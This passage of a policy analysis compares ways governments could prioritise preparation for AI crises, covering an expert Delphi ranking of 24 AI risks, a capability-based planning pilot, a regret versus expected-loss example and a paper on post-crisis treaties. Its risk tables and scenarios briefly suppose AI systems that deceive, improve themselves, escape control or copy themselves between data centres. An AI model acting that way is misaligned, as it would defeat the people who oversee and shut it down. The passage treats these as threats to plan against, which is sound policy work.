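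Scenario sets also go out of date. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American scenarios continued to shape the list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend agreeing in advance which developments will trigger a review. Planners should also publish the combinations they left out and explain why, so that anyone who disagrees can put one back.

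## Comparing scenarios to decide what to prepare for

A government can't prepare fully for every scenario. One way to choose is to rank the dangers by likelihood and severity and spend most on those at the top. Another is to look for preparations that would help in many scenarios. Ranking depends on estimates of likelihood, which are poor for AI. The second method avoids those estimates, but it can lead a government to spend heavily on crises that hardly anyone expects.

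### Ranking 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI risks with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

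The list had 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

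On the assumption that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the average estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
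| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, and competition between developers could contribute to either.

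### How far to trust the percentages

A million deaths is much worse than a loss of $100 billion. When American regulators assess a safety rule, they typically value each death it would prevent at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would equal more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% while one was imagining mass death and the other a year of cybercrime losses. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

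In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but a catastrophe there could mean 800 million deaths. The forecasts of human-caused epidemics are a closer comparison with the Delphi panel's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths comes to about 1.5% over five years, far below 21%. Either most of the 21% comes from cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses, or the panel was much more pessimistic than the epidemic forecasters.

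The participants' ratings may be too pessimistic. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, and some had put themselves forward. They rated only risks within their own expertise, and people often specialise in what worries them. The number who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI decisions that nobody can explain. Overreliance on AI ranked only twentieth for severity, but it ranked eighth when everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list.

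The percentages can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If a single event caused all 18, that chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary of its results, claims that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. The full study cites guidelines for American dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study how similar ones failed, so their risk estimates are better founded than a panel's opinion about AI. But even if the panel's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still justify a lot of spending, since a 1% chance of a million deaths is an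 expected loss of 10,000 lives.

Officials deciding what to fund should also consider how far action could reduce each risk, as well as how high the risk starts. The experts gave a second set of estimates for a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 points for both unsafe competition, to 7%, and dangerous capabilities, to 12%, even though unsafe competition started about five points lower.

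Five risks stayed above 10% even with these efforts: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. But the experts had no list of measures to judge, so each may have imagined a different policy. Nobody estimated what those policies would cost.

### Rating preparations against scenarios

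In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of capability-based planning, which starts from what a government can do. They object to ranking scenarios by likelihood because expert forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude, and because a plan made for the top-ranked danger can fail against a slightly different one, as the UK's influenza plan did. Capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency agencies already use, involves listing scenarios and what a government might need to do, then checking each capability against each scenario.

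These are the two-way questions behind their scenarios for the four classes of threat:

| Threat | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are they authorised to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
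| AI and biology | Does somebody intend it? Are they authorised? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend it? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does AI act without human approval? |

Covering every combination of answers would take 32 scenarios. The library has 28, although one of the paper's charts counts 29.

The team listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. It then asked three yes-or-no questions, or gates, about a capability in a given scenario:

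- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

Two scales rate a government's action from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from negligible to major. Externalities (X) measure the harm the action does. A 1 means the action only takes money and effort, and a 3 means it does severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. For example, cutting off an AI service might stop a dangerous system but also leave hospitals that depend on the service with hundreds of unread scans. Each scenario also has a severity score (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for an existential one.

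The ratings can then answer different questions, depending on what the government wants. The "no-regret" score of a capability is the number of scenarios s that pass this test:

|{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean "count". The score is the number of scenarios in which the capability is needed, helps at least partly, and does no severe harm when used.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that is useful in any future and never backfires, but the formula is a weaker test. Suppose cutting off AI services passes in 15 scenarios and does severe harm in five others, while a crisis coordination centre passes in 14 and does severe harm in none. The cut-off still ranks higher because the formula doesn't count the harm. This matters less if officials can tell which scenario they are in and avoid using the cut-off where it would do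 harm, but early in a crisis they often can't. The score also excludes price, so an expensive capability can tie with a cheap one.

### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two of them, getting government institutions to work on the crisis and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result held with more ratings, a government could start developing both before deciding how much risk to accept.

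The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities with a major effect (E = 3) and no severe harm. Mobilising institutions met this rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%. Coordination helps in many crises but seldom changes the outcome by itself. A government that funded only the capabilities that help most often could end up able to coordinate well but unable to shut down an AI system.

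Scenarios within a class varied about as much as scenarios in different classes. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. None were indispensable in a scenario about winning the race to human-level AI, which belongs to the concentration-of-power class. The team suggests that either its list of capabilities is incomplete or emergency response can't solve that problem. If scenarios within a class do vary this much, a ministry shouldn't assume that one plan for "loss of control" covers every case. It would learn more by asking who has access to the AI and whether the AI is improving itself.

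A response that needs 12 capabilities at once is also fragile, because building only 11 of them might achieve very little. If each were ready 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready at once only 28% of the time.

Governments seem better able to improvise against familiar threats. The gap between what scenarios required and what a competent government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, while few countries have an office responsible for stopping an AI system that copies itself between data centres. It is also a reason to spend first on threats that existing agencies can't handle, even if those threats are less likely.

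Mengesha and colleagues treat all of these rankings as tentative. They made the ratings themselves, and could only make an informed guess about the effectiveness of anything no government has tried. One person rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would make up to 9,100 judgements, so they tested whether language models could do some of the work, but they say the models' ratings must first be compared with experts'. The method also assumes a generally competent government, which not every country has, and gives no guidance on when to start spending. Their most practical suggestions, which are also cheap, are to decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis and to check that it knows whom to call at the AI companies.

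### When likelihood and robustness disagree

An invented example shows how the two approaches can lead to different choices. A government expects one of three crises and can afford only one of two preparations. Option A is a large stock of vaccines and a contact-tracing service. Option B is a general emergency reserve of staff, money and backup communications. Losses are in billions of pounds and include the cost of preparing. Regret is an option's loss minus the smallest loss the government could have had in that crisis.

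| Crisis | Probability | Loss with A | Loss with B | Regret with A | Regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Failed election | 0.2 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Market crash | 0.1 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

A's expected loss is 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 90, or £41 billion. B loses £50 billion whatever happens, so A is better on average. But A's maximum regret is £40 billion and B's is £30 billion, so a government that wants to limit how much more it could lose than it would have with the other option would pick B.

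B is also the robust choice if the government can accept a loss of up to £60 billion, because B stays within that limit in all three crises and A does so only in a pandemic. If the limit is £40 billion, B exceeds it in all three crises, while A still stays within it in a pandemic. Officials therefore have to agree on a figure for the acceptable loss before they see which option it would lead them to choose.

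The government may not need precise probabilities to choose. A has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the crisis is a pandemic is above four in seven, or about 57%. Two officials who estimate that chance at 60% and 95% should both choose A if they go by expected loss. If their estimates are 40% and 70%, the disagreement affects the decision, and regret becomes a more useful guide. Calculating this break-even point first can avoid a long argument about forecasts.

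Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which options are being compared. Suppose the government considers an option C, which would prevent all losses in a pandemic but lose £150 billion in either of the other crises. C's expected loss is £45 billion and its maximum regret is £100 billion, so it's worse than A on both measures. But because C would prevent all losses in a pandemic, adding it raises B's regret in a pandemic to £50 billion, while A's maximum regret stays at £40 billion. By this measure, the government should now prefer A to B, even though it rejects C. Officials could therefore influence the result by adding a bad option.

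Splitting the budget between the two preparations may be better than spending it all on one. If half of each preparation gave half its benefit, the loss would be £35 billion in a pandemic and £70 billion in the other crises. The expected loss would be £45.5 billion and, without option C, the maximum regret would be only £20 billion. However, some preparations lose more than half their benefit when halved. A contact-tracing service of half the size, for example, may be too slow to stop an outbreak at all.

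Expected loss is the better guide for decisions that a government makes many times, because good and bad luck even out. But if a single crisis could leave the country unable to recover, later good luck can't make up for it. It then makes sense to accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid the worst one, provided that the worst one is a real possibility and not merely imaginable.

### Preparing for an agreement after a crisis

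Some preparations are meant for the weeks after a crisis, when governments may agree to things they had refused for years. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States and China each want to win, other countries want access to the technology, and companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. An AI crisis could change this by making inaction worse for them than cooperation.

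The comparison covers three past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and authority to act. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and to stricter international rules on how much capital banks must hold, though poorer countries had little say in them.

WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. Afterwards, Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little international agreement because no institution had the authority to organise it.

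COVID-19 was far larger than WannaCry and affected every country, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and trusted different experts. The World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything. A later pandemic agreement omitted important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, or made them non-binding.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, people accept the relevant experts' authority, and institutions for cooperation already exist. Governments can't choose the crisis, but they can work on the institutions and the experts' standing. The paper asks them, along with companies and international bodies, to have several things ready:

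- draft treaties with a fixed core and optional parts, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI
- AI safety institutes with the money and legal authority to help run a crisis response, as well as to test models
- emergency powers with defined triggers and oversight by courts
- hotlines between governments, and contacts between their technical experts
- ways to shut down or restrict an AI system quickly
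- arrangements for companies to share information about failures
- joint investigations, so that countries can agree on what happened and explain it to the public

The best precedent for preparing a draft in advance is an amendment on refrigerants to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials drafted it years before countries were willing to adopt it, and once they were, in 2016, they agreed relatively quickly. The example shows that having a draft ready saves time, but because no sudden disaster changed countries' minds, it doesn't show that a crisis makes them sign.

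Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three crises for their differences, so the cases can't show how often a crisis leads to agreement. They acknowledge that climate change has so far produced commitments too weak for the problem. They call their approach second-best and don't want governments to wait for a disaster. The capability pilot's high rating for international action adds little support, because Mengesha and colleagues drew on Wilkinson and colleagues' paper when they listed what governments might do.

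Draft treaties and hotlines are worth preparing even if a crisis is unlikely to produce a treaty, because they cost very little compared with a stockpile or a bailout. Shutdown tools are harder to judge, since using one on a system that hospitals or banks rely on could start a second crisis. The kind of crisis also matters. A failure that froze banks in Washington and Beijing on the same morning would meet most of the paper's conditions. If one country's AI attacked the other's power grid, the harm would be unequal and the cause disputed, and the two governments would need the hotline long before the draft treaty.
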